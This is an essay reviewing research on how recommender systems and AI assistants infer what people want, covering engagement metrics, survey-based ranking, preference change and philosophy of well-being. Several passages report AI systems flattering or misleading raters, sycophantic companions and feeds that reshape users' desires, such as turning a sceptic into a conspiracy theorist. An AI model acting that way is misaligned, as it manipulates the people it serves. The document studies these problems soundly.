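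Longer sessions can also be good for her. If the platform finds videos that hold her reflective interest for longer, raising the span to 0.9 with no moreishness, she watches ten videos and gains 20. With a span of 0.8 and a moreishness of 0.83, she also watches ten videos but gains only 5. The platform can't tell these cases apart by session length.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximises engagement is worse for the user than other content the platform could have shown, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value. The second case doesn't involve impulses. Someone who wants to fix a tap may need a whole series of videos because nobody has shown her the short one that would have been enough. If the span rises from 0.8 to 0.9 while the value of each video falls from 3 to 1.5, her sessions double in length and her benefit halves.

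Moreishness isn't always harmful, because videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If the value of each video rises from 3 towards 4 as moreishness rises from 0 towards 1, the viewer benefits most when moreishness is about 0.55. Engagement is also a fairly safe guide when none of the videos is very moreish and all have about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to a party host, who can keep refilling the salad bowl without asking but should be more careful about refilling the crisps.

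The model shows how engagement and benefit could diverge, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the user can predict how a visit will go. Someone who underestimates her own impulsiveness would keep returning even though the visits left her worse off, so a lack of sudden departures wouldn't show that users are benefiting. And the model counts only the reflective side's benefits, so it assumes that this side should prevail.

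### Quick and slow choices on Facebook

People also click without thinking, even when they aren't tempted. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) investigated whether algorithms trained on quick behaviour pick up biases that users don't endorse. They compared two Facebook algorithms: News Feed, which ranks posts from friends that people scroll through quickly, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. The 300 users they surveyed reported deliberating more over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures.

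In the main study, 662 Facebook users in the United States shared their screens on Zoom while an interviewer recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed. The users rated each post written by a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see), and the interviewer noted the author's apparent race. Participants didn't know the study was about race.

Users rated posts by friends of their own race and of other races about equally. Yet when two posts had the same rating, News Feed placed the one by a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average, with a standard error of 0.21. That shift was small in a list of 60 posts but large compared with the effect of the ratings. A post by a friend of the user's own race that was in the bottom quarter of the user's ratings appeared about as high as a post by a friend of another race in the next quarter up.

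The researchers also recorded 60 friend suggestions for each of 436 participants. They detected no difference in these, and the sample was large enough to rule out an advantage of more than 0.19 places for the user's own group. They repeated the study with 200 Hindu and Muslim users in India, where News Feed placed posts by friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. They again detected no bias in friend suggestions, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

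The researchers had ratings, rankings and behaviour for 104 of the American participants. Of the ten posts each participant rated highest, 44.7% were by friends of the participant's own race. The share was 50.5% for the ten posts at the top of the feed, and 59.9% for the ten the participant had most recently reacted to or commented on. The feed's mix was therefore between what people said they wanted and what they responded to. The 59.9% figure partly reflects the feed's ranking, since people can only react to posts they have seen.

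The two algorithms are hard to compare because they differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, and Agan and colleagues couldn't inspect either one. Participants also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but suggested friends by how familiar they were. Some may have been reluctant to give an interviewer low ratings for friends of another race. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because none of the 50 participants they asked guessed that the study was about race.

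Their laboratory experiments isolate the effect of haste better. In one, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations, each with a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a slower clock. Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher, and one trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

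A second experiment with 753 white men found no significant preference for their own group, whether or not they were hurried. The estimated preference was slightly smaller for the hurried men (0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the unhurried men), yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices still showed the larger bias. Averaging over many choices can reveal a pattern too weak to detect in the raw data, but the two experiments together are only moderate evidence that haste causes the larger bias.

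### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

If quick behaviour distorts a feed, one possible remedy is to rank posts by people's answers instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, simulated this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers mixed these with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see others like it.

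Twitter's algorithm selected tweets that were 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values vary) angrier than those in the chronological timeline. Its tweets were also 0.24 standard deviations more partisan and 0.24 more hostile to the other political side. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side.

Overall, though, they said they wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Only the political tweets it picked did worse than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based timeline. So time spent and stated preferences roughly agreed for tweets in general but conflicted for political tweets.

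Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each person said she most wanted. It had less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between political groups than the engagement-based timeline. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side, and nearly all of the drop in hostility from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-based timeline, and readers felt no better about their political opponents.

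People's ratings on Facebook didn't favour their own race or religion, but their answers on Twitter favoured their own politics. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, asking people what they want would remove the biases they disown but keep those they are comfortable with. In a variant, the researchers broke ties between tweets that readers wanted equally by favouring those less hostile to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. But the preference for less hostility was the researchers' own, since readers hadn't asked for it.

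The simulation could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected. A full-scale version could search for civil tweets from the other side, which readers might welcome. The study also didn't test whether people liked the new timeline after using it for a week. Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer test, in which researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. One of the feeds they compared gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. It reduced exposure to toxic content, and participants enjoyed the platform just as much. The feed's designers wrote those rules in advance instead of inferring them from clicks or answers.

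### How and when to ask

Answers can be distorted too, for instance by how a choice is framed. *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, notes that people save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of their current pay. A system that learned from people offered the first arrangement would infer that they like saving, and one that learned from people offered the second would infer that they don't. Filling in a pension form is both an answer and an action, so relying on only one kind of evidence would not remove the effect.

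Even small differences in a question's wording matter. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues tested three questions about recommended videos on a large social media platform in 18 countries. They asked whether the video matched the person's interests, whether it was worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more like it. Each question received between about 59,000 and 76,000 answers. When the researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary noise explains some of the disagreement, but the correlations also varied with the subject. The intention to return was more closely correlated with time well spent for learning and do-it-yourself videos, and with interests for celebrity and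 fashion videos.

A platform that says it ranks by "what users tell us" still chooses which question to ask them. Bakhshi and colleagues recommend the question about returning because it best predicts whether people come back the next day. That makes sense for a company that wants visits, but it judges answers by how well they predict behaviour. Platforms need the answers because behaviour can be a poor guide to what people want. In the two-sided model, a user keeps returning even if each visit is worth only slightly more than nothing to her, so her return doesn't show that she values the visits much.

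People's choices also depend on when they make them. According to Morewedge and colleagues, Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. Adding a film to the list doesn't commit them to watching it that night, so the list shows what they think they should watch, while the viewing record shows what they felt like watching when they were tired. Neither fully captures their taste, because someone may want to have seen a three-hour documentary but not want to start it at ten in the evening.

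Survey designers face a similar difficulty in choosing when to ask. Bakhshi and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the video, while people still remembered it and how it made them feel, which reduces memory errors. But a person who has just been drawn in by a video is still in the mood that drew her in, and she might answer differently the next morning. Waiting would give her time to notice any regret, but she might also forget how the video made her feel.

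### Why do you want help with this email?

People often know what they prefer without being able to explain why. Morewedge and colleagues observe that someone can tell that one plate of nachos is better than another without knowing how she decided. If an assistant asks her to explain, she may give a plausible theory that doesn't match her choices.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) looked for a mismatch between what people chose and what they said mattered to them. They studied 50 people who regularly handle email at work. They used the language model GPT-5 to write 16 scenarios, one for each combination of four features: whether the email was urgent, whether the reply would take much effort, whether the sender was important, and whether the request was routine. Each participant saw 15 pairs of scenarios and chose the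 email in each pair that they would rather have AI help with, which gave 750 choices across the group. Participants then ranked the four features by how much each had mattered.

The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices to score how much people wanted help in each scenario. Effort had a correlation of 0.597 with these scores, and urgency had a correlation of about zero. The other two features had weak correlations that could be due to chance. Yet participants ranked urgency as the most important feature (average rank 2.06, where 1 is the top), followed by effort (2.18).

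Lai and colleagues then compared simple rules for predicting which email a person would choose:

| Rule | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on participants' rankings | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Based on participants' choices | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

The rule based on rankings did worse than one that ignored people's views. Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from what users accept and override rather than from a settings page that asks when they want help.

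The researchers' numbers support a weaker conclusion. Participants ranked effort almost level with urgency, but the researchers turned those rankings into weights of 40% and 30%. They fitted the best rule's weights to the same choices they used to test it, which gave that rule an advantage, but it beat equal weights by only 2.4 percentage points. The correlations also come from only 16 scenarios, so they are imprecise and could miss a moderate effect of urgency.

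The study is also relevant to timing, because participants explained each choice as they made it and then reflected on all of them at the end. They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of the immediate explanations and 66% of the later ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that stressful deadlines are easier to remember, and that wanting help with an urgent email sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard thinking. But the later explanations also averaged 2.8 themes each, compared with 1.03 for the immediate ones. Urgency's share of all themes rose only from about 20% to 24%, so most of the increase comes from people mentioning more themes overall.

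The "behaviour" in the study consisted of answers about imaginary emails, not drafting emails or using an assistant, so the study compares two ways of asking. Choosing between two specific emails was more informative than ranking general reasons. This is consistent with the Facebook audit, in which people rated particular posts instead of describing their taste in friends. To learn when to offer help, an assistant might do better to ask "Shall I draft this one?" than "How important are deadlines to you?"

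### Correcting actions with answers

Actions are better evidence of what a person wants when she chooses carefully between options she knows, sees the results soon, and has no habit or craving that conflicts with her judgement. They also reveal influences she isn't aware of. Answers are better evidence when the behaviour is fast or compulsive, when the question is whether she was glad afterwards, or when she has never had the chance to choose what she wants. Answers work best when they are about something specific she has just experienced and she has no reason to give a flattering reply.

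Actions and answers have complementary strengths, so a platform can use both. It can't ask users about every video, but it can ask about a small sample and learn where clicks mislead. Agan and colleagues propose collecting both clicks and ratings for some posts, then training a model to predict the gap between them from features of the post and the user. The platform can then correct its ranking for everyone, including people it never asked. For the pantry, Kleinberg et al. imagine a survey showing that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mostly don't mind. The pantry could apply this finding to customers who never took the survey, though it would be wrong about a 50-year-old who loves Doritos and doesn't regret eating them.

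When a platform has no answers from users, it may be able to compare actions that involve different amounts of thought. Suppose a woman is 8 percentage points less likely to click on a post from another group than on one from her own, and 4 points less likely to comment on it. If clicking is twice as automatic as commenting, a straight line implies that a fully deliberate choice would show no gap, but a curve that flattens out might leave a gap of 2 points. The data fit both, because nobody has observed a fully deliberate choice. To choose between them, psychologists would have to supply a model of how automatic behaviour works, and Kleinberg et al. say that such models mostly don't exist yet.

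An imperfect correction can still be useful. Search engines used to treat clicks as evidence that a result was good, until eye-tracking studies showed that people often click on whatever is near the top. Engineers improved the rankings by correcting for this bias, without understanding much else about what searchers had in mind.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook combines answers and behaviour on a very large scale. Facebook asks a random sample of people to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict these ratings from the main system's existing predictions of behaviour such as likes and viewing time. Facebook then uses the small model's score to move videos up or down in everyone's feed. When Facebook's earlier rules identified a video as matching a person's interests,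 the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new model, this rose to 63.2%.

In a trial with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Engagement could have risen because the videos were better or because they were harder to stop watching, but the ratings make the first explanation more likely. However, Meta trained the model on the same question it used to judge the result. A video can also match someone's interests without being a good use of her evening, so the woman who wishes she read more poetry might truthfully give a cat video 5 out of 5.

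Experiments can add evidence that neither clicks nor surveys provide. In one cited by Morewedge and colleagues, researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Participants reported greater well-being, and after the payments stopped they used Facebook 22% less than before. Some of their earlier use was therefore habit that they chose not to resume. A few clicks made after a break may be better evidence of what people want than many made before it, but few companies would pay customers to stop using their product for a month.

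An assistant that can hold a conversation has an easier option when it has few records of a user's behaviour, which is to ask. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to ask such questions for film recommendations. They started with complete profiles of people's tastes, which another model had written from their past film ratings. They removed one piece of information at a time, starting with the most specific, and generated a question that would recover each piece. They then trained the model on these steps in reverse. Given a partly filled profile, it learned to ask the question that would restore the next piece, so it asks about favourite genres before directors.

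Montazeralghaem and colleagues report that the training made the model considerably better at reconstructing profiles. Another language model played the user, looking up each answer in the full profile and replying "I don't know" if it wasn't there. This simulated user never changes its answer because a question is worded differently, claims to prefer documentaries in order to sound cultured, or puts urgency above effort. The method shows how to choose the next question when the answers are dependable. With a real person, the assistant would also have to compare her answers with what she later watches, and ask again when the two don't match.

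## How does the system change the wants and habits it reads?

When an assistant recommends a film and then checks whether its user watched it, it is partly measuring its own effect, since she may have picked the film only because it was at the top of the screen. The assistant's help changes what she does, and it then treats her changed behaviour as new evidence of what she wants.

Suppose a heating system detects that a family goes to bed at eleven, so it turns the radiators down at half past ten. The living room gets cold and the family goes to bed at a quarter to eleven. The system records the earlier bedtime and turns the radiators down fifteen minutes earlier the next week. After four rounds, everyone is in bed by ten, and the system's records look like those of a family that likes early nights. The recorded bedtimes would be the same whether the family had come to prefer going to bed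 early or still wanted to stay up until eleven in a warm room.

### Behaving so that a machine can understand

Søraker and Brey compare living with a device that infers desires to training a pet. A pet learns a command only if its owner gives it clearly and predictably, so they expect people to replace vague or subtle behaviour with movements that a sensor can't miss. Sal, for instance, might learn to roll over more vigorously when she wants coffee. If the device responds with a light or a sound, it may reinforce the new behaviour until she does it even where there is no device. Søraker and Brey worry most about children, who may be more susceptible to this conditioning.

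The comparison is weaker for assistants that understand language, since people can tell them what they want. But people write to them differently than to other people. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality than messages to language-model assistants, and 5.3% higher for grammar. The messages to assistants were shorter and more direct, but contained about as much detail and emotion. These users seem to take less care to be understood, unlike pet owners, who take extra care.

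People also unconsciously pick up the style of whoever they are talking to. According to *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), they do this with language models about as much as with other people. *Mind the Style* (2026) found only limited signs of it in a short navigation task.

There is stronger evidence that people deliberately adapt to feeds. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and gave 750 people two listening sessions. Before the second session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. The researchers controlled the recommendations, so the difference came from what people believed about the algorithm.

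The researchers told only half the participants to expect personalised recommendations at the end, and that half behaved differently on almost every measure. This suggests that they were trying to improve their recommendations, not just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a later survey, nearly half the participants said they did similar things on their usual platforms. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some ignored things they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too much of the same.

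A listener may sensibly skip a song she likes. Suppose hearing it is worth 1 to her, but she expects that playing it will bring five similar songs, each worth −0.3. Playing it is then worth 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so she skips it. A recommender that treats every skip as dislike will get her taste wrong. In an assistance game, by contrast, the machine models its user as teaching it and can interpret her actions accordingly. Cen and colleagues also point out that data collected under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another. If the company stops counting skips, she may start playing the song, although her taste hasn't changed.

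### Shared rooms and different cultures

Søraker and Brey also describe a television that learns its owner's tastes. It may lose that adaptation if someone else starts using it, so it works best when she watches alone, which may encourage her to do so. They note that some devices avoid this problem. A heating system can choose a temperature between two people's preferences, and some devices can store several profiles.

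An assistant that understands language can ask a family what they would all like to watch. But most of its stored data will still describe individuals. Someone who never watches musicals alone may love watching them with her daughter, and her own viewing record won't show that. Personal agents that work from one person's email and calendar are also harder to share than a television.

Gestures, facial expressions and body language vary between cultures. A device designed around one culture's habits may therefore misread other users, or work properly only if they copy those habits. Søraker and Brey feared that such devices could make cultures more alike.

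People who type don't need to gesture, but they still differ in how directly they ask for things. "It's rather warm in here" may be a request in one household and an observation in another. The pressure to conform may even have grown. If people pick up a language model's style as readily as a friend's, and millions talk to the same few models, their styles could converge, though the study of conversational style didn't test whether the effect lasts. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites more direct evidence from creative work, where generative AI improved what individuals produced but made the results less varied overall.

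### Earlier, present or later desires

The music listeners changed their behaviour to get more of what they already liked. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* what a system should aim for when it can also change what people like. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards, and add the person's cognitive state, θ (theta), which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action can therefore get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it.

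In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, and the first showing is worth −100 to him. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each showing is then worth +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose that it makes one choice a day and that a day without conspiracy theories is worth 0. Showing them every day then gives these totals:

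| Days | By Bob's first desires | By his desires each day | By his final desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |
| 30 | −3,000 | +2,800 | +3,000 |

Over two days, the system has harmed Bob if we judge by his first desires, made no difference if we judge by the desires he had each day, and helped him if we judge by his final ones. A system that maximises his final satisfaction should convert him immediately. One that maximises his satisfaction day by day should convert him if it will be running for at least three days.

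Using Bob's first desires as the standard protects him only because he began as a sceptic. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, then by the same standard the system should keep him one, and convert him again if he lost interest. Updating the system with his latest preferences might not help, because by then he would be asking for more conspiracy theories.

Serving someone's original desires can also make him miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him one, although he would rate each further period of that life at −10.

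Carroll and colleagues roughly match these standards to common training methods. Feeds that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks score each recommendation by what the person wants at that moment. A system that learns someone's preferences once and then maximises them uses earlier desires. Developers usually train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closest to using later desires. Such training can reward a model for flattering or misleading the people who rate its answers.

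One possible remedy is to stop systems from planning far ahead. A system that planned only one day ahead and went by Bob's desires each day would leave him alone. But it would choose clickbait, which people enjoy at first and which later makes them trust the feed less. A system that planned further ahead would account for this loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people.

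Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows a system to act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as inaction. Since the two Bobs disagree, the system may do nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but suppose the system were offering piano lessons that Bob hates at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same, yet many people would want the system to encourage him. They recognise this problem and conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right standard.

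The examples are simple, and they assume that the system knows exactly how its actions will change people. That makes the argument stronger, because the standards still conflict even when the system has nothing left to learn. A more serious limitation is that the model can't directly represent what people want to happen to their own desires. Bob might be fine with a good book changing his views but object to a feed changing them.

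### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran build their proposal around such higher-level preferences. They assume that people's preferences have several layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values), change over time, and form partly through interaction with tools and other people. They think it is unrealistic to stop AI from influencing preferences, so they aim to control that influence.

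Their model follows the state of the world, the person's preferences and her beliefs. It separates the system's actions from the way it presents information, frames choices and asks questions, because designers and institutions decide on the presentation even when an algorithm picks the action. The system estimates the person's well-being over the whole period and tries to increase it within five constraints:

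- Inner coherence: the total conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below a limit.
- Reflective endorsement: when she looks back at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity: the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
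- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Bounded influence has two limits. At each time *t*, the system compares her expected preferences with those under the baseline:

gap(t) = distance between expected θ_t with the system and expected θ_t under the baseline

The sum of the gaps must be at most B, and no single gap may exceed δ_max. Suppose a woman's taste for very short videos would stay at 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale if she didn't use a feed, but the feed raises it to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 over three weeks. The gaps between her taste with and without the feed are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. The feed breaks the rule if B is 0.5, but not if B is 1 and δ_max is 0.4. Kanwal and Tran mean δ_max to limit the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the gap. With B at 1 and δ_max at 0.4, her taste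 could also jump to 0.5 in the first week and stay there.

Bob's case shows why one constraint is not enough. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he approves of what the system did, so reflective endorsement doesn't protect him. Epistemic integrity does if the system can establish that the theories are false, and bounded influence does too if the limits are strict enough.

The designer still has to choose those limits, along with the layers of preference, the ways of measuring conflict and regret, the baseline, and the standard for factual error. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these choices involve value judgements as well as open research questions. How someone would have developed without the system may be a good baseline for limiting manipulation, but if she is addicted to something, leaving her alone may preserve the harm. They haven't tested the proposal on a working system, so for now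 it is more useful as a list of decisions designers need to make than as a method for making them.

### Have people's wants changed?

Many studies of feeds measure behaviour without establishing whether people's wants have changed. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw altered the emotions they expressed. They also cite research in which recommender systems narrowed what people chose without making them more satisfied. In both cases, people may have responded to what they were shown while their underlying desires stayed the same.

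Studies of AI assistants have measured preferences more directly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and could say yes to both.

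| Daily topic | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with ChatGPT made people more willing to confide in it. It is weaker evidence that they developed a new desire, since they may have wanted the same comfort as before and discovered another way to get it. In the researchers' shorter experiments, people who talked to an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience rated its support more highly than they had expected to, even if they had originally asked for a human. Shi and colleagues also measured whom people said they would choose, not whom they turned to.

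*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with an AI designed to agree with them, and others with a neutral one. Those with the agreeable AI came closer to being as willing to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their social lives slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The trial also measured one behaviour, how much time people spent with others, and found no difference, so the agreeable AI had changed attitudes but not, so far, this behaviour.

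If tuning a device to one person encourages solitary use, as Søraker and Brey feared, personalised assistants should have larger effects than ordinary ones. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 992 people who discussed their relationships with an AI every day for five days. One version had no information about them, one had access to their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. People felt closer to all three versions over time, at about the same rate. Their comfort with asking other people for advice fell with the first two versions, but not with the one that had the questionnaire summary. Personalisation therefore doesn't seem necessary for this fall. But every participant used an AI, so the fall might have come from spending five days thinking about difficult relationships.

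The clearest sign of a change in wanting comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, expressing emotions and talking about itself. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points.

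Yet participants became sadder about their conversations ending, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so part of it may have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across the trial, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions led to about one additional such case for every 23 users.

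Kirk and colleagues point out that developers typically train models on people's ratings of single conversations. The relationship-seeking versions had their biggest advantage in the first conversation, so training on those ratings would favour them, even though much of that advantage disappeared within a month.

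## When a person's desires conflict, which should the system serve?

A developer who trains an AI companion on ratings of single conversations has chosen to serve what people want at the time. If the developer used the same people's ratings from a month later, the companion would serve their later judgment instead. Designers make this choice whenever they pick a metric, the number that a system tries to raise or lower. The executives in Lyngs and colleagues' play propose four metrics.

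Suppose their company has to recommend something to the poetry reader for this evening, and has data on three activities, with ratings out of 10:

| Activity | How long she would keep at it | Her rating at the time | Her rating a week later | Rating by similar, older users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat videos | 50 minutes | 8 | 3 | 4 |
| Poetry | 15 minutes | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Phoning her sister | 20 minutes | 7 | 7 | 9 |

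If the company goes by engagement and her ratings at the time, it will recommend cat videos. If it goes by regret, it will recommend poetry, and if it goes by the experience of similar users, it will recommend the phone call. The remaining metric, how closely her life follows an expert or tradition she has chosen, might favour none of these options.

Philosophers have a similar dispute about well-being, or what makes a life go well for the person living it. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) sorts the answers into three kinds of theory. On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the one that best fulfils her desires. On objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or being a good parent, are good for people whether or not they want them.

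### What she most wants at the time

Randy, the play's libertarian, would keep the company's engagement data but check it against users' own ratings. An overlay would occasionally ask them to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they are doing what they most want to do, given their options. The software would favour activities that score well on both engagement and ratings, with some random variation so that it keeps learning. Randy expects addicts to reveal themselves by giving low ratings. He also thinks only the user is in a position to know what is best for her.

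Hedonism gives some support to asking people at the time, because on that view only their experiences count. But Parfit points out that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy don't feel alike. He thinks the common feature of pleasures is that people want them while they are having them. On the resulting theory, which he calls preference-hedonism, one experience is better for someone than another if she prefers it. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. On this theory, thinking in torment was better for him. Randy's question about what people most want to be doing would capture that, unlike a question about pleasure.

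Neither question would reveal a successful deception. If a companion flatters a man who strongly wants not to be deceived, and he never finds out, his ratings will stay high. Preference-hedonism implies that he has lost nothing. Parfit compares this view with what he calls the Success Theory, which holds that a person's life goes worse if his strong desires about it are not fulfilled, even if he doesn't know.

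Addiction is also a bigger problem for the overlay than Randy expects. Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, but makes her wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which he promises always to supply. She never wanted to be an addict and always regrets it, though less strongly than she wants each dose. Suppose her desire each morning has a strength of 10 and her regret each day has a strength of 2. If we add up the desires she fulfils and subtract those she doesn't, the total after 30 days is 300 − 60 = 240, so the drug seems to have improved her life. Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Yet if the overlay appeared as she reached for the syringe, she could truthfully answer 10. A feed could produce the same pattern by giving people an urge to check their phones every few minutes and then satisfying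 it.

Parfit solves this by counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The woman would prefer a life without the drug, whether or not she has already taken it. Her daily urges don't count separately, because she considered them when forming that preference. Randy could apply this by asking users whether they are glad that checking their phones is part of their day. But they would have to reflect to answer, and Randy thinks most people are too lazy to want to reflect.

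### What she regrets least

Harald, the company's user researcher, wants users to reflect on what they did. His system would show each user a timeline of her activities and ask how closely each one matched what her ideal self would do. By the time she gives a rating, the craving has passed and she has seen some of the consequences. The software would then recommend whatever minimised her regret.

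The company's ethicist, Nichola, replies that regret is an imperfect guide. People may regret whatever they did because the alternative looks better from a distance, or they may be content only because they don't know what they missed. Parfit shows that a lack of regret doesn't prove a choice was the better one. He imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, where he would never regret either choice. If a lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction.

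His remedy is to compare how glad he would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have read the play and only mildly glad to have gone to the party, the play gives him the better evening. A company can't observe both versions of one evening, but it can vary its recommendations and compare several evenings of each kind. This wouldn't help with decisions people make once, such as whether to have a child. It also fails when the activity changes the person judging it, as with Bob, the sceptic whom a feed turned into a conspiracy theorist, who would be very glad of the change.

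The designer also has to decide when to ask users what they want. Lyngs and colleagues wonder whether a user's real preference is her most recent one or an average over a day, a week or a year. Someone who stays up late to watch a film may regret it at work the next morning but be glad of it by the weekend.

### The desires she wants to have

Harald's "ideal self" is close to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to smoke. In his early work, Frankfurt used "wanton" for someone with no view about which desires should move him. Pomona College's notes on that work contrast the wanton with the unwilling addict, whose will is not the one he wants to have. A feed that relies only on engagement treats all its users as wantons because it ignores which desires they want to act on.

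In *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that wanting something doesn't always give a person even a weak reason to pursue it, although many philosophers think it does. He argues that a desire gives her the problem of whether to accept it as her own or reject it. He imagines suddenly having a desire, out of nowhere, to kill his beloved son. He thinks it would be preposterous to say that he had a weak reason to kill him, outweighed by stronger reasons not to. In his view, he has no reason at all, because he doesn't identify with the desire.

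The disagreement affects how a program should add up desires. A man who has sworn off gambling may still feel the urge to gamble. If the program gives that urge a weight of 9 and his wish to stay away a weight of 6, it will show him a casino advert. On Frankfurt's account, the program should give the urge no weight, however strong it is.

Frankfurt thinks people identify with most of their desires automatically, often without noticing. So an assistant only has to find the desires a woman has rejected, and doesn't have to ask whether she endorses her desire for tea.

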